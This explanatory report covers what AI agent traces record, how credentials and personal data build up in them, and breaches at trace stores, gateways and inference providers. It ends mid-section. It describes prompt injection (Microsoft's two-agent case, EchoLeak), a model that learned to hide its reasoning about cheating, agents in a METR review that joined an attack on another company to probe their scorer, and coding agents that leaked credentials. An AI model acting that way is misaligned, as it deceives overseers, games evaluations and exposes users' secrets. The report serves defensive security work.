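# Securing the logs of AI agents: what to record, encrypt, restrict and delete

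## What agent traces record and why they are kept

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task and lets the model choose which outside tools to use, such as a database, a browser or a payment system. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and process documents. They usually keep a detailed record of what each agent read, wrote and did, because an agent can act differently each time it gets the same task, and the program code alone does not show what it did. Engineers and investigators depend on this record, but it needs its own protection because it gathers customers' details, passwords and business secrets in one searchable place.

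### How an agent works

The language model inside an agent only produces text. Ordinary software around it, often called scaffolding, assembles the model's input, reads its output and carries out actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle. The software gives the model a list of tools and their definitions. The model outputs a structured request that contains a tool's name and the values to pass to it, called the *tool parameters*. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, where it may change what the model does next. This repeats until the model writes an answer instead of another request.

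*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes the sequence of messages left by a run of a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and acting. A system message gives the model its role and context, and a user message gives it the task. The model's output then has up to three parts: hidden reasoning, visible commentary and a tool request. If the model requests a tool, the next message contains the tool's output. The software then sends the model the whole sequence again, because models generally keep no memory between calls.

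A conventional program accepts input in a fixed format, such as a date and an account number. Microsoft's guidance on monitoring AI systems instead describes an agent's input as context that the system assembles as it runs, from the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, tool results, and any web pages, emails or documents the agent has fetched. Any of these can change what the agent does, so a record that omits one may omit the cause of the agent's behavior.

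### Logs, traces and spans

A *log* is a file or database to which a program adds an entry whenever something happens. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, points out that a single entry usually lacks context, such as where in the program it was called from. A *trace* supplies that context. It is the ordered record of everything an agent did on one task, and it consists of *spans*. Each span covers one piece of work, such as a model call or a tool call, with its times, inputs and outputs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define the span for a model call as a request to a model that either generates a response or asks for a tool call. Spans from the same task carry the same trace identifier, which lets software collect them and put them in order. The *trace store* is the database or service that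 keeps traces and makes them searchable.

It is useful to separate the *content* of a span from its *metadata*. Content is the text of prompts, reasoning, tool parameters and results. Metadata is everything recorded about them, such as times, sizes, names and status codes. If an agent issues a refund, the metadata shows that it called the refund tool at 14:02 and got a success code, while the content shows who received the refund and why.

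In an invented example, a shop uses an agent to handle returns. A customer, Ines Vogel, emails to ask for a refund on a wool blanket because the wool set off her eczema. The agent deals with the request in six steps, and the trace records each one.

| Record | What happens | Content | Metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer's message arrives | Her name, e-mail address and order number; the eczema | Time, length |
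| 2 | Model call: the model decides to look up the order | The shop's instructions, her message, the model's reasoning, its request for the lookup tool | Model name, duration, length of input and output |
| 3 | Tool call: the lookup | Parameters: the order number and an access token. Result: her customer record, with address, telephone number and past orders | Tool name, duration, status code |
| 4 | Model call: the model decides on a refund | Her message, her customer record, the reasoning that the return falls within the shop's thirty days, the request for the refund tool | Model name, duration, length of input and output |
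| 5 | Tool call: the refund | Parameters: order number and amount. Result: a confirmation | Tool name, duration, status code |
| 6 | Model call: the model writes the reply | The earlier messages and the text of the reply | Model name, duration, length of input and output |

The access token in record 3 is a string of characters that works as a password for programs. Anyone who has it can query the shop's order database.

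This is a *decision trace*, which also records why the agent acted, through its reasoning and the information it had. Records 2 and 4 provide this explanation. Without their content, a reader would see a lookup followed by a refund and have to guess how one led to the other.

### Three kinds of record

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) gives a more systematic inventory, sorting what an agent's software can record into three "surfaces". The operational surface covers each function the agent program runs, with a summary of the values it received, how long it took and whether it finished or failed. The cognitive surface covers the exchange with the model, including prompts, completions, plans and any reasoning the software can extract. The contextual surface covers traffic with outside systems such as web services, databases and file systems.

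In the refund, records 2, 4 and 6 are cognitive, while the database query in record 3 and the payment request in record 5 are contextual. Operational records cover the function calls beneath all of these steps. AgentTrace wraps the agent's functions so that each call produces one event when it starts and another when it completes or fails. The customer's message would first appear here, as a value that the shop's software passes to the agent. Every event on every surface has the same outer structure: its own identifier, the surface, a trace ID, a span ID, a precise time and a body. The common IDs let an investigator start from the payment in record 5 and work back to the reasoning in record 4.

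AlSayyad and colleagues present a design but report no trial of it, so their paper is better evidence of what software can capture than of how well the capture works. The cognitive surface looks the most fragile, because the software finds reasoning by searching the model's output for markers, tags or named fields. If a completion has no marked-off reasoning, the software passes the text through and logs no cognitive event. A contextual span for a web request can include the address and headers, and programs commonly put access tokens in headers.

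### What investigators do with them

Day to day, developers use traces for debugging. Suppose the shop's refund reaches the wrong person, another customer called Vogel. The metadata shows only that all six steps finished and returned success codes, so somebody has to read the content to find the fault.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of agent failures into system factors (training, the developer's standing instructions, the scaffolding), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information supplied) and cognitive errors. Cognitive errors are visible failures to observe, understand, decide or act, and the term doesn't imply that the model thinks as people do. The misdirected refund could come from any of the three. The scaffolding might have cut the order number short before it queried the database. The database might have held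 two customers under one number. Or the lookup might have returned both customers and the model picked the wrong one.

The paper then matches each item in a log to the causes it can help expose. User prompts and outside information can reveal contextual factors, and scaffolding logs can reveal system factors. The model's reasoning, its responses and actions, and the metadata can help reveal all three kinds of cause. Since nobody knows in advance which cause will matter, Ezell and colleagues advise developers to store complete inputs and outputs by default, for both the model and the other components. AgentTrace records less detail. Its events contain summaries of arguments and results and excerpts of reasoning, which would show that the lookup returned something but perhaps not that it returned two people.

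Recorded reasoning is often the only direct evidence of why an agent acted, but it can be misleading. Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that what a model writes down does not always match the process that produced its answer. They also cite research in which developers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating and it learned to hide the behaviour. Recorded reasoning should therefore be compared with the information the agent had and what it did next.

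Attacks are a second and arguably stronger reason to keep content. In the typical attack on an agent, *prompt injection*, someone plants instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Microsoft describes a case with two agents. An e-mail agent asks a research agent to look something up on the web. The research agent fetches a page with hidden instructions and passes the text back. The e-mail agent treats that text as trustworthy and forwards sensitive documents to outsiders. Conventional monitoring detects errors, delays and outages, but this attack causes none because every component works as designed.

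According to Microsoft, analysts can use logs of prompts and responses to find the exact moment at which an agent stops following its user and starts obeying instructions that an attacker put into retrieved material. These logs often contain the earliest sign of a new kind of attack, before anyone has written a rule to detect it. Analysts can also use them to check whether an attempted attack changed the agent's behaviour, which matters to a security team with hundreds of alerts and few people. Some attacks spread over many turns of a conversation, each harmless by itself, and for these Microsoft recommends using the same identifier throughout the conversation. Microsoft sells monitoring tools for agents and has an interest in customers recording a great deal, but its argument still holds, because an injected instruction is text and a log that omits the text cannot contain it.

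Investigators need a full record to reconstruct an attack or failure that has done harm. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an e-mail with hidden instructions make the assistant disclose private data. Researchers reported it and Microsoft fixed it, but outsiders cannot tell from the public advisories whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests or recognised them and complied anyway. These two faults probably call for different repairs. Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need the e-mail itself, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning to determine which one occurred.

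Policy documents on AI agents use the term *auditability* for the requirement that authorised people be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and after it. The requirement now covers an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, so developers are expected to log how the agent broke its goal into parts, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its choices. In the refund example, they would keep the reasoning in record 4 even though the payment in record 5 already proves that the refund took place.

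Recording an agent's reasoning can help investigators work out why it acted as it did. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts of OpenAI agents, including the raw reasoning, for the independent evaluator METR. An AI classified the motives of 100 agents that had joined an attack on another company. It found that about 60 mainly wanted to understand the program that scored their work, while roughly 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check the classification closely and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart, but without the recorded reasoning they would have had to infer both from the agents' actions and messages.

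Logs are also kept for accountability. If a customer or an auditor disputes a refund made by the shop's agent, the shop should be able to say who allowed the agent to pay out money, and within what limits. This gets difficult when one agent hands work to another. Surapani and colleagues observe that each agent may present a valid credential while no record connects the final action to the person who asked for it. They regard such a call as more dangerous than one with no credential, because it looks legitimate. They cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. They want logs to hold the original instruction, the chain of delegation, the permissions in force, the tool's inputs and outputs, and the outcome of each policy check. Even then, a cryptographic signature can prove only that the holder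 of a certain key delegated authority to an agent, not that a person intended the particular payment that followed. For some systems, the law also requires record-keeping of this general kind.

### The fuller the log, the better the target

Each of these uses is a reason to record more. Microsoft's *Observability for Generative AI and agentic AI systems* lists the user's identity, inputs, responses, the sources of retrieved material, and each tool's name, arguments, permissions and outputs. It then tells organisations to balance investigators' needs against privacy and data minimisation, the practice of recording and keeping only the data that a stated purpose needs, but leaves each organisation to decide how. Surapani and colleagues call the tension with privacy intrinsic, because a complete log may contain the full task, the agent's intermediate reasoning, personal data it retrieved and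 details of its credentials, which makes the log "a high-value target".

An investigator who wants to know why the money went to the wrong place needs the customer record in record 3 of the refund trace, to see whom the lookup returned. The investigator also needs to know which credential the agent used, to see what it had permission to do. A thief who copies the same trace gets Ines Vogel's address and telephone number and learns that she has eczema. If the access token in the trace is still valid, the thief can also use it to look up the shop's other customers.

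## How secrets and personal data build up in traces

Passwords and personal details turned up in logs long before companies ran agents. In September 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €91 million for storing some users' passwords in plain text on its internal systems. Meta had told the regulator about the problem in 2019 and had not made the passwords available to outsiders. The commission still found that Meta had failed to secure the passwords, and to notify and document the breach as the law requires.

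Meta stored those passwords by mistake. In a conventional program, a developer chooses the values that go into each log entry, so a password in the log is a bug that somebody can find and fix. But if the shop has switched on content recording, its agent's trace holds whatever text passed through the agent. The shop's developers cannot know beforehand what Ines Vogel will write, what the lookup will return or what the model will generate from them.

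### How sensitive data enters a trace

The shop needs an order number and a reason for the return, and Ines Vogel's reason is medical. People also type things into a chat that no form would have asked for. tianpan.co's *The AI Observability Leak*, a post on a personal engineering blog, describes a company whose recorded prompts and responses contained customers' medical summaries, secret keys for the payment service Stripe that support staff had pasted by accident, and the full text of a confidential acquisition memo that somebody had wanted summarised. The story is second-hand and the company is unnamed, but data could plausibly reach the logs this way. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, gives the example of a programmer who pastes a failing request to a web service into the chat to ask why it fails, without removing the key it contains.

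Tools often return more data than the task needs, because many return whole records. To approve a refund, for example, a model needs only the date of purchase, but the lookup puts the whole customer record into the trace. When an agent searches documents, everything the search retrieves also goes into the trace, even if one sentence would answer the question.

Coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer, can access more. Developers commonly give programs passwords and keys through *environment variables*, named values that a program can read when it runs, and often keep these values in a file called .env. The file should contain only harmless test keys, but developers often use live ones. According to a post on eve.gd (2026), they do this because smaller services may offer no test mode, and building a local imitation takes a lot of time. When a coding agent reads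 the file, the key becomes part of a tool result.

The agent can also pick up a key without opening that file. *SlotGuard* (2026) gives an example from an audit of agents' session logs. A debugging command printed a list of running programs, and one entry contained a key for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which a developer had written into the command as a fallback in case the environment variable was empty. The software then added the whole list to the conversation. No user had typed the key into a prompt, and a scanner that looks for the usual pattern, a name followed by an equals sign and a key, could easily have missed it. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes the same route in skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. A script prints a credential to the screen, and the printed text enters the model's input.

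Sometimes an agent exposes secrets while searching for missing information. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. The assistant instead read all the environment variables on the computer and exposed live passwords.

Credentials can also enter traces through the connections between agents and tools, as the access token in record 3 did. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It found that 88% of the servers required credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for granting a program limited access without handing over a password. These figures do not show how many keys end up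 in traces, because a well-built server keeps its key away from the model. Fixed keys make a leak more damaging because they generally work until somebody revokes them, so a copy in a month-old trace may still open the account.

### What agents pass to each other

Developers often split a task between several agents, and the messages between them become part of the trace. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how much private data these messages contain. It used 1,000 test tasks, 250 each from healthcare, finance, law and corporate administration. Each task came with a "vault" of private fields, typically 29, of which the agents needed about three. For example, to schedule a medical appointment, an agent needs the patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis. Two experts in each domain decided which fields a task required.

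Five models attempted every task twice, once as a single agent and once with a coordinator delegating work to a second agent. This produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs. The researchers counted a leak whenever a field the task did not require appeared in the final answer, in a message between the agents or in their shared memory.

Splitting the work between two agents reduced the share of final answers that leaked private data from 43.2% with a single agent to 27.2%. But private data leaked into the messages between the two agents in 68.8% of runs, and into their shared memory in 46.7%. In 41.7% of runs, it leaked into the internal channels but not into the final answer. That figure is a share of all runs, although the paper's abstract describes it as the share of violations that a check of final answers would miss. Such a check would have missed about three in five of the runs that leaked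 anywhere.

A smaller test, with 100 tasks per model, examined logs directly. Depending on the model, agents sent unneeded private data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of tasks, and such data appeared in the logs even more often. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it appeared in tool parameters in 74% of tasks and in logs in 85%. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' reasoning. An agent may consider a private detail and decide not to pass it on, but its reasoning, including that detail, is still logged.

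This study counts data as leaked if it travelled further than the task required, even if no outsider saw it. That definition suits a trace store, because anything passed between agents can end up there. The models tested are old by late-2026 standards, so the exact rates may not carry over to newer ones. A small language model judged most of the leaks. In a separate check, it wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless passages and missed about 7% of real leaks. Errors of that size are too small to produce the gap in leak rates between messages and final answers.

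The leaks are hard to find by searching because 184 of the 226 that the researchers sorted by type were rewordings. For example, a model would write that a patient was receiving treatment for diabetes where the vault held a diagnostic code.

### Private data in reasoning

Investigators particularly want a model's reasoning, and models tend to fill it with private data even when developers tell them not to. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 invented user profiles, each with 26 fields such as name, age and health conditions. The researchers combined every field in each profile with eight situations, such as booking a restaurant or a doctor's appointment, to make 4,160 prompts. Each prompt contained the profile and asked for one field, and the model had to decide whether sharing it was appropriate. The researchers also told the model to use placeholders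 in its reasoning, such as "<name>" for the person's actual name.

The models almost never followed that last instruction. Six of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in fewer than 1% of their reasoning passages, and the best, DeepSeek-R1, did so in about 5%. Actual private values appeared in 19% to 78% of the passages, depending on the model, and in roughly half for six of the eight models. The researchers read 100 leaking passages and found that about three quarters simply restated one fact from the profile. For example, when the question concerned the user's age, the model wrote down the age before deciding whether to reveal it.

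The design probably pushes these numbers up, because a model asked for someone's age is likely to mention it, whereas an agent handling a refund has no particular reason to mention eczema. Green and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on such single questions rather than on full agent tasks, and they tested only models whose reasoning is openly available.

The researchers also forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175 (a token is a word or a piece of one). The models' answers then revealed less private data, and their privacy scores rose by about 10 percentage points on average. But private data appeared in the reasoning about 12 percentage points more often. A company that checked only the answers would conclude that longer reasoning had improved privacy, even though its stored traces contained more personal data.

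Green and colleagues also tried removing private data from the reasoning itself. They let each model finish reasoning, replaced every private value with a placeholder, and then let the model answer. On average, the privacy of the answers improved by about 3 points, but the models' usefulness fell by about 8. This gives developers who want a capable agent some reason not to edit its reasoning while it works, and to protect the record afterwards.

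Later work has found the same pattern with other people's records instead of the user's own. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tested four families of models that can reason before they answer. In 3% to 49% of complete replies, protected information appeared only in the reasoning. Switching on reasoning reduced the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that leaked protected data from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies exposed such data when the reasoning was included. An additional instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference for any model. Google's Gemma 4 exposed records in 16% of replies in its 12-billion-parameter version and 3% in its 31-billion version. Most of the models reasoned in English and sometimes translated German, French or Italian records, so a filter looking for the original wording would not recognise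 them.

Reasoning can also add information that nobody supplied. From Ines Vogel's message, the model might infer that she has a chronic skin condition and would prefer cotton. The shop would then hold a new, possibly wrong statement about her health that exists only in the trace.

### How one item becomes many copies

The model receives the whole conversation again at each call, so a trace that records the full input of every call stores the early parts many times. An item that enters the trace once and is followed by *m* model calls appears in it 1 + *m* times.

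The refund trace holds four copies of the customer's message, one in record 1, where it arrives, and one in each of the three model calls (records 2, 4 and 6). It holds three copies of the customer record, which arrives in record 3 and is repeated in the two later model calls. The number of copies of the access token depends on how the developer built the agent. If the shop's software attaches the token after the model requests the lookup, the trace contains it once, in record 3. If the developer instead wrote the token into the model's instructions and left the model to fill it in, the trace contains seven copies. Three are in the instructions, which are included in every model call. One is in the request the model writes in record 2, one is in the lookup in record 3, and two are in records 4 and 6, where the earlier request is repeated as part of the conversation.

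Longer tasks make this much worse. If every call adds *t* tokens to the conversation, the first call has an input of *t* tokens, the second 2*t*, and so on. Over *n* calls the trace records

*t* + 2*t* + ... + *nt* = *t* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens of input. With 50 calls that each add 1,000 tokens, this comes to 1,275,000 tokens, although the conversation contains only 50,000 tokens of distinct text. The average piece of text appears 25.5 times. Doubling the number of calls to 100 roughly quadruples the total, to 5,050,000. In practice the number can be lower, because some agents summarise or drop old messages when the conversation gets too long.

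Recording complete inputs can help diagnose failed runs. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 traces of failed agent runs, each with the complete input of every step, and asked AI-based diagnostic tools to find the step that had caused the failure. One of the better tools found the right step in 30% of cases with everything available, and in 19% without the inputs. A trace store doesn't need 25 copies of a message to provide these inputs. It could keep each message once and list which messages went into each call.

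These copies make data harder to remove. If the shop deletes the customer's details from record 3, they remain in records 4 and 6. The copies may also look different from the original. In the test traces in *Where the Evidence Lives* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a customer's e-mail address could recur inside a web address or in base64, an encoding that makes it unreadable at a glance but that anyone can reverse.

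### Copies outside the trace store

Text often leaves the company before anyone opens the trace. If the shop rents its model from a provider, every model call sends the conversation to that provider's servers. Coding agents may send more than the conversation. Sonar cites press reports that a security researcher caught Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, uploading developers' entire code repositories to cloud storage. The researcher had put a canary credential, a fake key planted to reveal leaks, in a .env file, and it appeared unmasked in the uploaded data.

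Many companies also send their traces to an outside monitoring service so that engineers can search them easily. In the case tianpan.co describes, an engineer set up the connection during a hackathon by installing the service's software and entering a key. The company then sent the service the full, unredacted text of every prompt and response, which the service kept for 400 days. The company had never signed a data processing agreement with the service, and its security team discovered all this only later. There had been no attack, and the monitoring software had worked as intended.

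Inside the company, traces are useful for more than investigating failures. Once the shop has repaired the fault that sent a refund to the wrong Vogel, a developer may save the trace as a test to check that every new version of the agent handles the case correctly. A manager may queue a sample of conversations for staff to rate. The shop may also train a model on its successful refunds. Each use creates another copy, often under looser rules than the original. If the shop keeps one trace in its own store, sends it to a monitoring service and saves it as a test, the three copies of the customer record in that trace become nine. Training is the hardest use to undo, because a model can memorise passages from its training data, and deleting the trace afterwards does not remove them.

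### Transcripts on developers' machines

Coding agents usually keep a transcript of each session on the developer's own computer, outside the trace store and its access rules. According to the blog rentierdigital, for example, Anthropic's Claude Code writes a file for each session, with one line for every user message, model reply, tool call and tool result. The file collects whatever the agent has read or printed, though it doesn't repeat the whole conversation at every call. A single developer can build up a lot of this material. *Soei* (2026) counted 45 sessions between late April and early October 2026 in the transcripts of Microsoft's Copilot agent on one author's workstation. They contained 102,233 records and 20,577 tool executions, an average of more than 450 executions per session.

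There is little evidence on how many secrets these transcripts hold. rentierdigital cites one developer who reported finding five distinct secrets in 34 session files after about 30 days of use, but a single person's count is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

Much better figures exist for a related file, which stores Claude Code's settings. When a developer approves a command and selects "don't ask again", Claude Code saves the command, including any password it contains, word for word in this file. According to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026), the security company Apiiro examined 104,185 copies of this file that developers had published on GitHub. It found 1,379 real secrets in 1,122 of them, or about 1%. Apiiro did not try the credentials, so nobody knows how many still worked. It found another 1,160 secrets in older versions of the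 files, in shared settings and, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026), in agent chat transcripts that developers had stored with their code.

The share of files containing a real secret averages 1% but rises sharply with file size. KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026) reports that one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained one, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. The file grows as the developer approves more commands, so the risk builds up with ordinary use. Secrets probably build up faster in transcripts, which record the output of commands as well as the commands themselves, although developers have less reason to publish transcripts.

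Some developers deliberately publish their transcripts. The programmer Simon Willison likes to share those of his Claude Code sessions but worried that they might reveal one of his keys. He released a tool, *scan-for-secrets 0.1* (Willison, 2026), that searches the files for known secrets before he shares them, including the altered forms that keys take when software stores them as data. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions, partly from logs that developers had added to public repositories. One of its sources was *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of sessions whose developers had opted in to public logging. Before releasing *SWE-chat*, its researchers used one program to remove names, e-mail addresses and telephone numbers from the conversations, and another to remove credentials. The original logs, however, stayed in the public repositories as the developers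 had uploaded them.

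## How stored prompts and traces have been stolen

A thief can copy an agent's prompts from wherever they are stored, such as a trace store, a monitoring service or a folder of test samples, or intercept live requests on their way to the model. Rules about storage help only against the first kind of theft. If a shop deletes its refund agent's traces after thirty days, a thief who breaks into the trace store gets at most thirty days of traces. But a thief who intercepts live requests can keep the copies for as long as they like.

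A stored trace can also contain data that live requests do not. If the shop's software keeps the access token out of the model calls, intercepting those calls exposes Ines Vogel's message and her customer record, but copying the trace also exposes the token in record 3. Encrypting the connection does not prevent interception at the provider, which normally has to decrypt a request before running the model on it.

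### Stores left open

In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could query a database belonging to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek without a password. The database held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Anyone who found it could also have changed or deleted entries. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it. Wiz had found it within minutes, so other people may well have found it earlier.

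302.ai, a platform that offers many AI models through one account, exposed 17.6 million files. Nobody has confirmed any malicious access, which can mean either that no attacker opened the files or that the company had no record of who opened them. A company can tell which is true only if it also logs who reads its stored files.

AI systems are often carelessly configured. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints (addresses where a program accepts requests) exposed on the internet. Only 2% of them had a login check at the web level. Many of the others may store no prompts, so the count is a poor measure of how much data thieves could have taken.

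People also publish secrets in files they mean to share. Truffle Security, which makes a tool for finding leaked keys, searched every public dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets. One credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data covering, by the company's estimate, 3.7% of the world's population. Agent traces probably make up a small part of these datasets, but a company that publishes its traces as training data could easily add to the total.

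### A key in a public repository

Together AI's *Security event* (2026) reports the theft of prompts that customers sent in June and July 2026 to the company, which runs AI models for others. Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026) describes the incident, based on the company's account. While testing its software, Together had collected samples of requests to three models, mostly on four days between 24 June and 14 July, and kept them in a private repository on Hugging Face. An AI coding agent then committed a credential for that repository to one of Together's public code projects. Together's automatic scanner found the credential and the company reversed the change, but an outsider had already used the credential to download the samples.

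The thief needed only one credential to open the samples, and no access to the servers that ran the models. The samples were a secondary copy, much like the refund trace that the shop's developer saves as a test. The scanner detected the credential only after it was public. Reversing the change that exposed a key leaves the key in the project's history, so its owner also has to revoke it.

Together now checks every proposed code change for credentials and is moving to keys that expire sooner or give access to less. It has also made zero data retention the default for new accounts, which means it promises not to store prompts and responses after processing a request. This change addresses the fault most directly, because attackers can't steal samples the company never stored. Customers with older accounts who send sensitive data have to turn it on themselves.

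### Breached suppliers

When the shop rents a model, its customers' data is only as safe as the servers of the provider and any suppliers it uses. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* that a second security incident at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, exposed customer data and some chats from Notion AI, the assistant in the document app Notion. Many of the people who wrote those chats had probably never heard of Fireworks.

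NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes a break-in that reached both stored logs and live requests. The attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, open-source software for running language models, to execute code on one of NEAR's servers, then reached other parts of its infrastructure. The attacker downloaded account details for about 100 users from a system behind a chat product that NEAR had already deprecated, and took chat history, settings and logs from 18 agents on an older deployment. Keys belonging to two customers of NEAR's cloud service were also exposed in logs, and NEAR revoked them.

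Both the chat product and the agents' deployment were left over from earlier versions of NEAR's service. Companies easily forget the logs of systems they no longer develop, but a thief can still read them. If NEAR had deleted those agents' old logs, the attacker would have found less.

Deletion would not have protected the live requests. NEAR reports that on 8 November the attacker could have seen requests as the server processed them, including those in NEAR's confidential mode, but the company did not establish whether the attacker did. This mode uses confidential computing, hardware protection that hides data even from the server's operator. NEAR explains that it cannot protect against a flaw in the software inside the protected area, where SGLang was running. The company found no sign that anyone had opened stored private conversations or uploaded files.

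### Flaws in monitoring software and gateways

A monitoring service holds the traces of many companies, so a single flaw can expose all of them. LangSmith, LangChain's service for recording and studying agents' traces, has had at least two serious flaws. In the first, which Noma Security described in 2025, an attacker could publish an agent in LangSmith's public library with a hidden setting that sent its traffic through the attacker's server. Anyone who tried the agent then gave the attacker their prompts, uploaded files and the API key they used for the model. The attack intercepted data in transit, so it would have worked even if LangSmith had stored none of it.

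The other flaw, which Miggo Security described in 2026, gave access to stored traces. If a logged-in user opened a specially prepared link, LangSmith sent that user's session token to the attacker. With the token, the attacker could read the account's past traces, including any database queries and customer records in the tool calls. LangChain has fixed both flaws. In 2025, Langfuse, an open-source program for the same purpose, had a less serious flaw that let a logged-in user list the names and e-mail addresses of another organisation's members, but not read their traces.

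Criminals as well as researchers have found flaws that expose prompts. Many companies send all their model calls through a *gateway*, a program that keeps the keys for each provider and can log every prompt. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attacks on LiteLLM, a widely used gateway. LiteLLM checks a new tool connection by running the command in the connection's configuration, so an attacker who can submit a configuration can choose what the server runs. A second flaw, in a web framework called Starlette, lets the attacker do this without logging in. Attackers who can run code on a gateway can generally read its logs and keys, and watch new requests pass through. Wiz reports that outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that combine the two flaws. Any other tool that tests a configuration by running it has the same weakness as LiteLLM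 if attackers can reach it.

### How the Dragos study caught prompt thieves

A customer usually can't tell when somebody has copied a prompt, because the model's answer still arrives normally. In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, described a way to detect such theft from outside. Between July and November 2026, his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing bait, and watched for anyone who took it.

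Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, lists the bait as passwords, server names, web links and keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, each one unique. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, adds that the AWS keys worked but the accounts behind them were empty. A thief who tried one would get in and look around, and the researchers could watch.

Researchers can trace a leak with a canary credential, a new key that they put into a single request and use nowhere else. They record when they sent the request, to which service and with which privacy settings. The key is too long to guess, so anyone who later logs in with it must have read the request or a copy of it, and the researchers can look up which request it was.

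Researchers cannot always tell from the key which company the request leaked from. anoni.net's *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the affair, explains that a request often passes through several firms before it reaches the server that runs the model, and each of them can read all of it. Researchers can narrow down the source by comparing requests. If keys sent to one provider by several routes all leak within the same hour, the leak probably happened at the provider.

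A planted Amazon key is better evidence of theft than a planted link. Programs may open links automatically, for example to check them for malware, so a visit shows that software processed the prompt but not necessarily that anyone stole it. There are few innocent reasons to log in to Amazon with a key from a customer's prompt. The method cannot detect a thief who reads a prompt without using the bait, so its results are a minimum.

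### Three compromised providers

The study found attackers inside three *inference providers*, companies that run models on their own servers for others. Moore did not name the providers. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the three knew about the attackers until Dragos told them.

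In the largest breach, the attacker got all of the couple of hundred AWS keys that the researchers had sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, each in exactly one request. The provider was handling customers' requests at the same time, and Dragos concluded that the attacker had almost certainly copied those too. The stolen keys' share of the study's prompts, about one in 10,000, is therefore a poor measure of the danger to customers.

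Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model processed them, so the attacker was probably copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems. An attacker in that position doesn't need stored logs, and would still have had a copy of each prompt even if the provider had deleted it immediately after answering.

In the other two breaches, anoni.net reports, some of the stolen requests were marked for zero data retention. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote. Even a provider that honors that setting has to hold a prompt in memory while processing it. Someone used keys from two of the providers on a single rented server, which suggests that the same attacker was inside both at once.

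### Resellers who read the prompts

Other people in the study collected prompts without breaking into anything. On one marketplace for access to AI models, sellers compete to handle customers' requests at the lowest price. Some sellers switched on request logging and kept whatever came through. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, using a Mac in France, tried to log in to servers as the administrator by manually typing passwords taken from two prompts. Someone also used that Mac to test several of the planted AWS keys.

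Customers could end up using these sellers without choosing them. One of the keys tested on that Mac had gone to a different company, a *router*, which passes each request to a provider that can handle it. The router had forwarded some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling any customer. It has since told Dragos that it stopped. When the researchers traced about 2,000 routes, they found several hundred systems they could not identify. They also found a seller who added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt.

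If the shop used such a router, the customer record in record 4 of the refund trace could end up on a stranger's laptop. Deleting the sellers' stored logs could in principle have limited the damage, but the shop could not delete logs it did not know existed, and the people who controlled them wanted to keep the contents.

### Prompts that AI companies kept or passed on

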